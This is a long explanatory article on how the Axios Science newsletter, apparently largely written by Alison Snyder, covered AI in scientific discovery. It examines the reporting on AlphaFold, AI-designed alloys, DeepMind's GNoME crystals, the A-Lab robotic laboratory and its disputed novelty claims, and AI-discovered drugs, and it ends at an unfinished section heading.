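# Alison Snyder's Axios coverage of AI for scientific discovery, from AlphaFold onward

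## Who is Alison Snyder, and how did Axios Science cover AI in research?

Alison Snyder is a science journalist and editor who led Axios Science, a weekly email newsletter that the US news company Axios published from May 2017 to September 2024. During those years, scientists began to use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, pick out promising materials, forecast the weather and suggest hypotheses. The newsletter and the Axios website covered that change for readers with a few minutes a week to read about it.

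According to her Aspen Ideas biography, Snyder studied chemical engineering at MIT as an undergraduate and has master's degrees in botany from New Zealand's University of Canterbury and in journalism from New York University. She was an executive producer at The Washington Post, where she ran the editorial team of its events arm, Washington Post Live, and she has also written for Scientific American, The Scientist, The Lancet and The Daily Beast. At Axios she became a managing editor. Aspen Ideas lists her areas there as science, space and transportation, while the investment firm SOSV lists science, health and world news.

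Her later career is harder to date. Axios' author page, *Alison Snyder*, still describes her as the newsletter's author, so it isn't reliable evidence of her present job. The latest story it lists, about American AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, ran under her byline on May 18, 2025.

### The newsletter and its form

Axios (2017) announced the newsletter as a weekly on medicine, space, neuroscience and physics "and more", with a first edition on May 18, 2017. The announcement did not mention AI by name. In the farewell edition of September 5, 2024, Snyder wrote that the newsletter had run for 7.5 years (Axios, 2024). That is a few months longer than the time between the two editions, perhaps because Axios was running science pieces on its site before the newsletter began.

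A typical edition was 1,400 to 1,800 words long, with the word count and a reading time of five to seven minutes at the top. It opened with "1 big thing", continued with two or three shorter items and links to other outlets' reporting, and closed with "Something wondrous", a discovery chosen to delight readers. AI stories usually came first, but some came at the end, including one about a contest to read the burnt papyrus scrolls of Herculaneum from X-ray scans.

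Each item followed Smart Brevity, the Axios house style of short bulleted passages under fixed labels. Axios sells Smart Brevity to other organisations as a writing tool and employs trainers to teach it. Snyder's colleague Eileen Drage O'Reilly manages those trainers, according to Axios' *Eileen Drage O'Reilly* (2026).

A good example is the lead item of October 6, 2022, *Material concerns* (Snyder, 2022), which reported on a study in the journal Science whose team used AI to search for new metal alloys. One unlabelled sentence gives the news that AI and automation help scientists choose which experiments to run. "Why it matters" adds a sentence about the economic pressure for faster and cheaper materials. "The big picture" lists uses (batteries, drugs, semiconductors), quotes Olexandr Isayev, a chemist at Carnegie Mellon University, on the "next revolution", and describes the standing of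 China and the United States in materials research. "What's happening" describes how new materials can take decades to reach the market.

The study itself arrives only with the fifth block, "Zoom in". The elements that usually go into alloys allow some 10^50 combinations, far too many for trial and error. The team wanted an alloy of several elements in similar proportions that would also keep its size as the temperature changed, a property useful for storing and transporting natural gas. "How it works" then sets out the method:

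1. A model looks for correlations between the composition of known alloys and their properties, using data of which some is over a century old, and generates hundreds of thousands of candidates.
2. A neural network cuts these to about 1,000.
3. Physical theory and computation reduce them to about 20.
4. The researchers pick the best three and measure them in the laboratory, and the results go back into the model for the next round.

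This loop of proposing, testing and retraining is called active learning. Team member Ziyuan Rao, of the Max Planck Institute for Iron Research, said six rounds produced two new alloys in two to three months, whereas the usual experiments take years.

In the next block, "Yes, but", Snyder wrote that making a material is a separate hurdle from finding it. Keith Butler, then at Queen Mary University of London, explained that AI models are much harder to train for making materials. "What they're saying" covers the shortage of data in materials science. In the last block, "What to watch", Gabriel Gomes of Carnegie Mellon predicted that language models would be "very hot" in the physical sciences the following year. His prediction held up, and by December 2023 Butler was telling Axios that language models had started to make an impact in materials research.

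The "Yes, but" label shows skimming readers where to find the objection and makes it obvious when a reporter has none. But the objection under it can be weak. Butler's caveat was about the field at large, and it barely applies to the alloy team's result because the team had physical samples to measure. *New AI territory* (Snyder, 2023), a newsletter interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, uses Hassabis's own remark that open-source release is no panacea as its "Yes, but" and quotes nobody else.

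The coverage is weaker on methods and uncertainty. The alloy item gives no figure for how little the two new alloys expand, no comparison with alloys already in use, and no count of the model's other suggestions that failed. Readers have to work out for themselves that three measurements a round for six rounds would make about 18, of which two were worth announcing.

Comparing the newsletter and web versions of a story sometimes shows what was cut. Axios (2024) sent subscribers a story on August 22 about efforts to look inside language models, and Axios' *Shedding light on AI's black box* (2024) is a longer web version. Both mention that OpenAI found 16 million "features" in its model GPT-4, combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to concepts. Only the web version includes the main reason to be careful with that number, which is OpenAI's warning that many of these features are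 difficult to interpret because they have no clear pattern or the neurons activate spuriously.

### Who wrote what

Snyder's colleagues wrote some of Axios Science. The emailed editions of 2022 and 2023 have "By Alison Snyder" at the top, but she credited colleagues for their items. Andrew Freedman wrote a drought story in October 2022, and Caitlin Owens worked with Snyder on a March 2023 piece about the origins of COVID. Snyder also shared the lead item in the penultimate edition, on insect-borne disease, with Tina Reed (Axios, 2024).

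Others also took charge of whole editions. Axios lists the August 25, 2022 edition under O'Reilly's name. In the farewell, Snyder thanked Freedman, "who authored this newsletter for more than a year", without saying when. An edition written in the first person may therefore not be hers.

Most archived copies of the web stories have no byline, but two match newsletters that can be firmly attributed to Snyder. Axios' *AI searches for new materials* (2022) repeats the alloy item almost word for word, and the story on language models shares most of its text with an edition listed on her author page. It is safer to credit the other unsigned pieces to Axios.

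The main pieces on AI in science, with Snyder's name where her authorship is secure, are these:

- July 22, 2021: Axios' *AI accelerates solving some of biology's longtime cellular mysteries* (2021), on 350,000 protein structures from AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure-prediction system.
- October 6, 2022: Snyder on the search for alloys.
- March 2, 2023: Snyder's interview with Hassabis.
- March 23, 2023: Snyder (2023), in *An algorithm's advice*, on how chatbots might affect human judgment.
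- August 17, 2023: Axios' *AI is speeding up scientific discoveries and helping to spot new ideas* (2023), on models that look for ideas scientists tend to miss.
- December 2, 2023: Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023), on GNoME, DeepMind's system for predicting stable crystals, and a robotic laboratory in Berkeley.
- May 9, 2024: Axios (2024) on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules.
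- June 20, 2024: Axios (2024) on confident but inaccurate answers from chatbots.
- July 25, 2024: Axios (2024) on training AI with the output of other AI.
- August 22, 2024: Snyder on the inner workings of language models.
- September 5, 2024: Snyder's farewell edition.
- November 24, 2024: Axios' *AI's scientific path to trust* (2024), on a forum of scientists in London.

In the Hassabis interview, Snyder wrongly dated the 350,000 AlphaFold structures to "last summer", meaning 2022. Axios had reported them in July 2021.

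### Predictions and experiments

Nearly all of these stories depend on the difference between conventional software and machine learning, which a short item can easily blur. Conventional software follows rules written by a programmer, while a machine-learning model starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a program feeds the model an example whose answer researchers already have, measures the error in the model's output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the model can do well on new cases if they resemble its examples closely enough. According to the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, AlphaFold was trained on 170,000 proteins with known structures.

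Such a model uses earlier measurements to predict a result that nobody has measured. An experiment measures it directly. To determine a protein's structure, for example, researchers traditionally grow crystals of the protein and analyse them with X-rays. Some models give each part of a prediction a confidence score, which estimates how reliable it is. The score helps scientists decide what to test first, but it comes from the same model and can't replace the test.

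The alloy study alternated between computation and measurement. Computation, including the physics calculations, narrowed hundreds of thousands of candidates to 20, and only the final three in each round were measured experimentally. "Identified two new alloys" is fair wording for such a result. Axios's December 2023 story on GNoME opened more loosely, with the claim that an AI model "discovered more than 2.2 million hypothetical materials". Further down, Axios warned that a structure that is stable on a computer may be impossible to make, and that a material still has to perform once it is made.

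Butler told Snyder that AI is worse at synthesis partly because there are no data on what cannot be synthesised. A model trained only on successes has little basis for learning where failures begin, and more examples of successes would not fix that. Experiments are also expensive, so materials scientists have few results to train models on, and these come from different laboratories under different conditions or sit in companies' private databases. Isayev called the alloy work "impressive" because the team had managed with so little data.

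### What she meant to keep watching

In the lead item of the farewell edition, Snyder listed the subjects she would keep following. She was cautious about AI. In September 2024 she saw "massive gaps" between existing systems and a human-like intelligence, and thought closing them would take some combination of better algorithms, more computing power and new theory. She also asked how anyone could establish that an AI system deserved to be trusted with important decisions.

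Snyder had looked at the human side of that question in March 2023. Gaurav Suri, a psychologist at San Francisco State University, told her about a 1930s experiment in which Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room with a stationary light, which appears to move, and asked them how far it moved. People in groups adjusted their estimates toward those of the others. Suri wanted to know whether a chatbot would influence people in the same way. Snyder found mixed evidence on whether people trust algorithms. Most people say they prefer human judgment, but in studies by Jennifer Logg of Georgetown University and a co-author, people who needed a specific prediction preferred an algorithm's advice. Logg's paper was unpublished at the time, but it agreed with earlier research.

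Under the heading "Science of science", Snyder noted the worry that scientific progress is slowing despite heavy investment. She wrote that self-driving labs and synthetic data could change how research works. In self-driving labs, AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Synthetic data are generated by a computer in place of measurements or human writing. Axios had reported in July 2024 that such data can fill gaps in a chatbot's knowledge but also destabilise the model. Hassabis told Axios that his hoped-for model of a whole cell might need synthetic data from physics simulations if microscopes cannot record enough inside living cells.

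Most of the farewell list, however, is about countries. Snyder wrote that a nation's competitive edge now depends on ideas and expertise as well as trade and manufacturing, and she quoted Xi Jinping, who had called high technology the "main battlefield of international competition". She judged that no country dominated science overall, with China, the United States and the European Union each leading in a handful of fields. She also thought the West's focus on China led it to overlook other countries' ambitions, such as India's biotech partnerships and Saudi investment in AI and space.

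This interest shapes many of the AI stories. The alloy item mentions China overtaking the United States in materials publications before it discusses any alloys. The GNoME story turns to government investment and China's lead in publications, jobs and degrees right after the headline numbers. The May 2024 edition follows AlphaFold 3 with a US Department of Energy plan to build AI for science and national security. The rivalry explains why governments pay for the research, but counts of papers and degrees measure effort and don't show whether a predicted material can be made or a predicted drug will work.

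## How did she report AlphaFold and its promise for new drugs?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but for about 50 years nobody could reliably calculate the folded shape from that order. Drug companies want to know the shape because most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein and changing how it behaves. A chemist who can see the pocket has a better chance of designing a drug that fits.

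Before AlphaFold, researchers usually had to determine a protein's shape by experiment. They had to produce enough of the protein, purify it, find the right conditions and collect good data, and they could fail at any of these steps. Only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the public archive of measured structures, often covering only a fragment of the protein, as Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues noted in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021).

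### CASP and the first two AlphaFolds

Since 1994 a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested programs that try to calculate the shape instead. Every two years the organisers give teams only the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures other laboratories have measured but not yet published, so the teams cannot look up the answers. The organisers then compare the predictions with the measurements.

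The main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the width of a small atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and 100% within 8, the prediction scores about 84. Assessors treat anything above 90 as roughly as good as an experiment, since experiments have errors too.

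DeepMind first entered the competition in 2018. Its original AlphaFold beat every other team, but Fortune (2021) described it as still far short of experimental accuracy, and its median score in the hardest category was only 59. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in 2020, was a completely different model that compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, and the network combines such clues with patterns from the roughly 170,000 structures it was trained on. The 2020 test included more than 100 proteins. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), and Fortune (2020) reported that its predictions for most of the rest were also highly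 accurate.

Axios covered the result in December 2020, in an item whose author is uncertain. The item gave the two-thirds figure, wrote that DeepMind "says it solved" the problem, and said that a structure is one step in making a drug. The attribution was sensible, although the claim also had support from outside DeepMind. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reported that John Moult, who co-founded CASP and leads the team that runs it, also thought the problem was in some sense solved. AlphaFold 2 had solved the resting shape of a single protein chain, but it was weaker on complexes of several proteins. By May 2024 Axios had dropped the attribution and wrote that earlier AlphaFold models had "solved one of biology's toughest problems".

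### What the 36% counted

In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put 350,000 predicted structures online for anyone to use. Axios covered the launch in another story whose author is unknown. It featured John McGeehan, the director of the Centre for Enzyme Innovation, who had given DeepMind seven enzymes that he was studying as a way to break down plastics. His team already had experimental structures for two of them, and AlphaFold's predictions matched both. He thought it had saved his project several years. Two matches are a tiny sample, but these were proteins he needed for his research.

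Axios also reported that 36% of the 350,000 models had "high confidence", which was wrong in two ways. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues had counted residues, the individual amino acids in a chain, rather than models, and their 36% covered only human proteins. The database included 365,198 proteins from 21 species, according to *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications*. Axios attributed the 36% figure to scientists at a press conference, so one of them may have stated it imprecisely.

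A single protein structure predicted by AlphaFold often has both good and doubtful stretches, but a reader of the Axios story would conclude that about 126,000 of the structures were good and the rest doubtful. AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 70, the backbone of the chain is generally correct, and above 90, the side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often touch a drug, usually point the right way too. In the human set, 36% of residues scored above 90 and 58% above 70. For 44% of the proteins, the prediction was confident along at least three-quarters of their length.

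The local score is the useful one for drug research. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues looked at DGAT2, an enzyme that helps the body store fat. The median score was 95.9 across the whole protein and 93.7 in a pocket they identified. They fitted a known inhibitor into that pocket on a computer, which gave them a hypothesis about how the inhibitor works, but they said experiments would have to confirm such hypotheses.

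A low score doesn't always mean that AlphaFold failed. Many proteins have disordered regions, flexible stretches with no fixed shape, and an earlier estimate put 37% to 50% of human residues in them. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* reports that 78% of the residues in predicted disordered regions scored below 50, the level at which users should ignore the coordinates. Disorder probably also explains why the scientists in the Axios story could say that AlphaFold 2 gave a "good prediction" about 95% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with 58% of residues unless it refers to proteins that have a shape to measure.

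Fortune made a similar mistake a year later. Kahn (2022) wrote that only 17% of human proteins had known structures before AlphaFold, but the 17% was also a share of residues. By then the database had grown to more than 200 million predictions, covering nearly every catalogued protein, as Hassabis announced in *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (2022).

### AlphaFold 3 and its invented structures

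The most detailed AlphaFold story led the newsletter on May 9, 2024. Snyder probably wrote it, since the edition credits no other writer. The website version, Axios' *Google DeepMind's new AI predicts how the molecules of life interact* (2024), is almost identical.

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. Axios gave the example of a virus entering a cell. A protein on the cell binds to a protein on the virus, and the molecules change shape, which starts the process that lets the virus in. If researchers knew the details, they might be able to interrupt that process with a vaccine or antiviral drug.

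Axios explained the method in one sentence, as a cloud of atoms that the model refines step by step, and compared it to image generators such as DALL-E. The technique is called diffusion. During training, a program takes a known structure and moves its atoms by random amounts, sometimes slightly and sometimes enough to make the structure unrecognisable. The network learns to estimate the original positions from the scrambled ones, given the list of molecules involved. To make a prediction, it starts with random positions, estimates the structure, moves the atoms part of the way there, and estimates again. These steps settle the overall arrangement first and then the fine details. Different random starts can end in different structures, so the model ranks them by confidence.

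Axios explained the risk of AlphaFold 3's diffusion model well. AlphaFold 2 tended to draw disordered regions as long, loose ribbons, which users could easily recognise. A diffusion model has learned to turn noise into realistic structures, so it can produce a plausible shape where the real protein has none. Axios called this a biological form of hallucination. John Jumper, a director at Google DeepMind, told Axios that the model reports low confidence in these regions and that his team had reduced the problem by adding more data. According to the AlphaFold 3 paper in Nature, the added data were predictions from an AlphaFold 2 model, which taught the new model to draw disordered regions as loose ribbons too. Axios didn't mention where the data came from, though it would have been a good example for its July 2024 story on training AI with the output of other AI.

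The accuracy figure needed more explanation. Axios gave a range of 40% to 80%, "depending on the interaction", without saying what counted as a success or which interactions scored lowest. The Nature paper uses different standards for different molecules. The predicted position of a small molecule must be within about 2 ångströms of its measured position, and AlphaFold 3 achieved this for about 76% of a standard test set. The standard for two proteins is looser, and a prediction can pass if they meet at roughly the right surfaces. Axios left out the 76% figure, which was near the top of its range and the most relevant to new drugs, since most drugs are small molecules.

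Even a correct position doesn't show how tightly the molecule binds, which matters a great deal in a drug. Hassabis said at the launch that "we can predict how strongly it will bind", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Google DeepMind Releases New AI Model Version for Drug Development*. AlphaFold 3 outputs a structure and confidence scores but no measure of binding strength, and Axios did well not to repeat the claim. Another team later released Boltz-2, an open-source model that does predict binding strength, a task BioWorld described as a major bottleneck in drug discovery.

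Axios didn't mention the business interest. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company under the same parent, and Hassabis was chief executive of both, as Fortune (2024) reported. Axios did report that DeepMind's free server restricted what scientists could model, particularly drug candidates, and that some scientists thought this would limit its impact. It didn't name those scientists or mention that the model was for non-commercial use only. A reader who knew about Isomorphic might have suspected a commercial reason for the restrictions. In November 2024, two months after the newsletter ended, DeepMind released the code and the trained model for academic use, according to an update to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024).

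Both people Axios quoted by name worked for DeepMind, but Jumper offered an important caveat: "These problems we're doing, we wouldn't consider them solved." Hassabis hoped to model a whole cell eventually, and warned that the difficulty rises almost exponentially. His caution was justified. In late 2025 DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said that simulating an entire cell was still some way off and that researchers first had to understand the nucleus, according to Briefly's *AlphaFold Changed Science. After 5 Years, It's Still Evolving*. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) covered a proposal for a "digital organism" that would simulate a drug's effects from molecules up to people. Its scientists compare it to a flight simulator, but still describe its abilities in the future tense.

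### From predicting proteins to designing them

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, while protein design looks for a sequence that will do a particular job, such as sticking to a virus. Axios led its newsletter with protein design on November 17, 2023, again with no other writer credited. The story explained how researchers train language models on DNA and proteins instead of text. The models have to break a sequence into units, as a chatbot breaks up words, and find connections between stretches of DNA that lie far apart. Joshua Dunn, a biologist at Ginkgo Bioworks, compared this to pulling sentences from different parts of a book to understand its meaning.

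In the newsletter, Dunn is "extremely optimistic" that language models will work some of this out. The longer web version, Axios' *Large language models learn to speak biology* (2023), adds a problem that the newsletter leaves out. A model has to take in enough DNA to detect signals spread across a chromosome while still detecting mutations to single letters, and Dunn thought the usual way of splitting text into units might not allow this.

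Both versions end with a warning from Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University and the biotech company Genentech. Cho said that generating new molecules is only a first step, and perhaps not the biggest hurdle. People can't judge a new protein by reading it, as they can a chatbot's English, so "the burden of validation is ... enormous".

That warning would have been useful in June 2024, when Axios covered the startup EvolutionaryScale in *Ex-Meta experts at AI-biotech startup offer tool to create new molecules* (2024). The company had trained its model, ESM3, on 2.78 billion natural proteins and prompted it to generate a new version of green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make parts of cells glow. The result was only 58% identical to its closest known relative, a difference the company equated with 500 million years of evolution. Axios reported the comparison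 but not how brightly the protein glowed, and quoted nobody outside the company. The company's chief scientist, Alexander Rives, did acknowledge that drug companies were right to be sceptical, because computation had not delivered what people had promised.

Rives is now head of science at Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Biohub released new ESM models and a map of 6.8 billion proteins, which it called "a world model of protein biology". This time Biohub also had laboratory results for possible medicines. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) covers the design of binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, which Biohub tested against five disease targets.

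A designed protein still has to prove safe and useful in patients, but it can do so. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Scientists are using AI to dream up revolutionary new proteins* (2022), South Korea authorised a COVID vaccine based on such a protein in June 2022, but researchers had created the protein nearly a decade earlier by laborious trial and error.

### The antibiotics in the year-end list

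Axios' *A year of discovery* (2023), an unsigned list published on December 31, included "finding a new class of antibiotics" among the year's advances in AI-assisted science. The same sentence called DeepMind's predicted crystals "possible new materials". The antibiotics needed a similar qualifier because, as Scientific American's *New Class of Antibiotics Discovered Using AI* made clear, they were candidates that worked against resistant infections in mice. The list's "Yes, but" concerns evidence that disruptive research is slowing down and doesn't address whether the compounds would work in people.

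The antibiotics came from James Collins's laboratory at MIT and the Broad Institute, which took a different approach from AlphaFold's. The researchers test many compounds on bacteria, train a model on the results, and use it to search for others likely to work, rather than starting with a protein's shape. More recently they have used AI to invent compounds. MIT News reported in August 2025 that the team had designed more than 36 million compounds and screened them by computer, and that the best appeared to kill bacteria by disrupting their membranes in new ways. In *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics*, Collins Lab now counts nine new antibiotics. That count covers compounds found or designed, and doctors can't prescribe a compound until it has passed clinical trials.

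### Has AI produced a drug?

As a research tool, AlphaFold has done what the coverage promised. More than 2 million researchers had used AlphaFold 2 by July 2024, according to Gartenberg's *How we built AlphaFold 3 to predict the structure and interaction* (2024). In October 2024 Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, and David Baker of the University of Washington won the other half for designing proteins. DeepMind was never alone in the field. Axios noted in 2021 that Baker's university had released a rival system, RoseTTAFold, a week before the AlphaFold database.

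Progress on drugs has been slower. Structural biologists still measure structures at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold and use its predictions alongside their experiments. More basic research now goes into proteins that had no known structure, but early drug development has shown no clear shift towards them. One reason is that proteins move. Gabriel Monteiro da Silva, a chemist at Genesis Therapeutics, told The Hospitalist (2024) that they are "basically molecular springs", and a drug can bend the pocket it is meant to fit. Fudan University's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* quotes Paul Adams of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as saying that AlphaFold "changed everything and nothing", and points out that such tools can't simulate how a protein changes over time or behaves inside a cell.

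The other reason is that most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) put the chance of finding a drug and getting it into trials at about 35%, and the chance of a drug in its first trial reaching approval at 9% to 14%. Together, these give a new project a 3% to 5% chance of success. If AI made the search for a candidate succeed every time, the odds would rise to 9% to 14%, but most projects would still fail unless AI also chose better candidates or better diseases to target. That would be a large improvement for an industry that spends about $2.5 billion per new drug, failures included, but it would not provide cures on demand. Axios was right to caution in 2020 that knowing a protein's structure is only one step.

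Many candidates are now in trials. Boston Consulting Group counted at least 75 drugs and vaccines from "AI-first" companies by January 2024, according to Fortune (2025). IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, links to 2026 counts of about 175 programmes, none of them approved. Such counts depend heavily on definitions. One of the 2026 counts starts from only about two dozen in late 2023, about a third of Boston Consulting Group's figure for around the same time.

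Axios' *Friday's science stories* (2025) reported in November that no drug "discovered exclusively by AI" had reached the market. "Exclusively" is a very strict standard, since chemists and doctors work on every drug, but no drug had been approved under a looser standard either. Axios (2026) wrote in March that AI-designed treatments were probably still years from widespread use. One of the most advanced candidates is rentosertib, Insilico's treatment for lung scarring. The company used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 186. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and the interval includes gains that patients would barely notice.

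## What did she report about AI in materials research and weather forecasting?

In October 2022, Axios covered a search that produced two alloys that barely expand when heated, after six rounds of prediction and measurement. *Machine learning-enabled high-entropy alloy discovery* (Rao, Tung and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures that the story left out. The team started with only 699 data points, very few for machine learning. They cast 17 new alloys, plus a sample of Invar, the classic iron-nickel alloy, for comparison. The two best new alloys expanded by about 2 millionths of their length per degree, so a one-metre bar would grow by 0.002 millimetres. Earlier alloys of the same type, with several elements in similar proportions, expanded by about 10 millionths at best. Invar expands by only 1.6 millionths, and its discoverer won a Nobel Prize for it in 1920. The new alloys therefore roughly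 matched a very old material, but the hope is that alloys of this kind will have better mechanical properties.

The measurements also show how much the model learned. In the first round it predicted an average expansion of 3.6 millionths for its three alloys, but the laboratory measured 6.5. By the third round the measured average had fallen to 3.7. The team then added copper, for which it had only three earlier data points, and the average hardly improved over the next three rounds. The team was also lucky. The model predicted that one of the first three alloys would be the worst, but it was the best, at 1.4 millionths, and the team would have missed it if they had measured only the alloy the model ranked first.

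Keith Butler's caveat in that story was about the difficulty of making a material. Rao and colleagues avoided most of that difficulty by choosing a property that depends mainly on an alloy's ingredients and little on how it is processed. The caveat mattered much more a year later, when DeepMind published its predicted crystals.

### What GNoME predicted

GNoME searches for crystals that should be stable. A compound is unstable if its atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other compounds, because it then tends to break up into them. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) searched for stable crystals using two neural networks that estimate energy. For the first, they replaced elements in known crystals with others, which gave more than a billion candidates for the network to sort. The second network takes only a chemical formula as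 input. When a formula looked promising, the researchers tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

In another use of active learning, they checked the best candidates with density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of the first network's choices that passed rose from under 6% to over 80%. For the network that works from formulas, the share rose from under 3% to 33%.

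The alloy team's loop included laboratory work, but GNoME's ran entirely on computers. So if the quantum calculation is wrong about some kind of crystal, further training teaches the networks the same mistake.

The headline figure of 2.2 million is the number of structures that were stable compared with the crystals in earlier databases. Many of them were less stable than other new predictions, and once the researchers compared everything together, 381,000 were left, or about 17%. Axios gave both numbers in December 2023 and said the smaller group held the best candidates for a laboratory. Snyder used only the larger number in January 2024, in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim*, an interview with DeepMind's chief operating officer in Davos, though she called the structures "possible new materials".

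By the time of the GNoME paper, chemists working independently had made 736 of the predicted structures. That is good evidence that some predictions are right, but those 736 are only about 0.2% of the structures predicted to be stable.

### The A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

Axios's December story also covered the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory whose team had reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's predictions. The experiment was therefore a small test of predicted crystals in general, and it gave little evidence about most of GNoME's 381,000.

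Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how the laboratory works:

1. A model trained on published recipes suggests up to five ways to make the target, and a second model suggests a temperature.
2. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and grind up the product.
3. An X-ray machine records the product's diffraction pattern, the set of peaks that a crystal produces when it scatters X-rays. Software uses the pattern to identify the compounds in the sample.
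4. If the target makes up half the sample or less, an active-learning program proposes another recipe.

Axios gave several sensible caveats. Some of the 17 failed syntheses needed more heat or better grinding, which are routine for a chemist but were beyond the A-Lab's software. Butler said that robots would struggle with syntheses that need intricate glassware, and that the models don't explain their choices, although explanations might teach chemists something new. Axios also noted that testing a material's properties is slow and expensive. But nobody in the story questioned whether the 41 materials were new.

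On January 8, 2024, less than six weeks after the A-Lab paper appeared, chemists at Princeton and University College London posted the first version of a critique, which a journal published in March. In the critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection was that the predictions ignored disorder. A predicted crystal gives each element its own set of positions, but in a real crystal similar elements often share positions at random, especially when it forms in a hot furnace. The quantum calculations describe crystals at absolute zero and cannot handle a position that is part magnesium and part nickel, so they always predict an ordered version of the crystal. Chemists may already know the disordered version well. Leeman and colleagues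 thought this probably explained two-thirds of the claimed successes.

For example, five of the compounds contain lead and antimony and are related to the pigment Naples yellow. Chemists had described disordered forms of all five in the 1980s, so the A-Lab's versions would have been new only if their atoms were ordered. For some of them, X-rays could hardly have detected the difference.

Leeman and colleagues also found that the proposed structures matched the X-ray data very poorly in half of the samples the A-Lab team classed as full successes. Three of the compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals. The critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they acknowledged that their analysis wasn't definitive. They praised the robotics and thought the suggested recipes were reasonable.

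Nature has since published Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*, in which the A-Lab team explains that "new" meant new to its prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four as inconclusive, which reduced the result from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and "inorganic" has replaced "novel".

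The two sides still count successes differently, because the A-Lab team includes partly disordered versions of the target compounds. By that definition, the A-Lab can make most of the compounds it is given, which is useful. But it didn't show that robots had found dozens of unknown materials in 17 days. Active learning also contributed less than the Axios story implied, since 30 of the 36 successes came from recipes based on the published literature.

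Axios Science returned to the subject on August 8, 2024, seven months after the critique first appeared. The lead item, *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* (2024), is probably Snyder's, as it credits no other writer. It repeated the claim of "more than 40 new materials" and added in parentheses, "A team of researchers called that result into question." She was right to include the challenge, but one sentence was too little. A reader couldn't tell who the critics were, or whether they thought the robots had failed to make the materials or, more important for a story about discovery, had made ones that were already known.

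### How many predicted crystals are real?

GNoME's predictions were also disputed. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of any that were new, believable and useful all at once. They picked ten entries at random from the stable set and found a known structure type that matched each one. More than a tenth of the entries in the whole set contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. One ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so its compounds are unlikely to be used in batteries.

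Ten entries are a small sample, but Cheetham and Seshadri also compared the symmetry of all 384,870 entries with that of known crystals. Forcing similar atoms into separate positions usually makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's set all lack a centre of symmetry and account for about 34% of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the database of known crystals, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1%. This suggests the disorder problem affects a large part of GNoME's predictions. Cheetham and Seshadri were still impressed that the method could find new compositions within a known structure type.

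The best way to settle the matter is to try making the crystals. In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, reported trying to make 34 compounds from three public databases, which did not include GNoME's. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the results with X-rays. Only three compounds both formed in a predicted ordered structure and were new to science. Ten came out as disordered versions of the prediction, and many others separated into several compounds.

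That is a success rate of 9%, though another method might have produced some of the compounds that failed. Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe an earlier team that made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds, all from one well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of its 15. With rates this far apart, the number of predicted materials is a poor guide to how many a laboratory could make. The choice of targets matters a great deal, and chemists who know a family of compounds seem to choose better targets than those drawn from a general database.

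### How much faster are self-driving labs?

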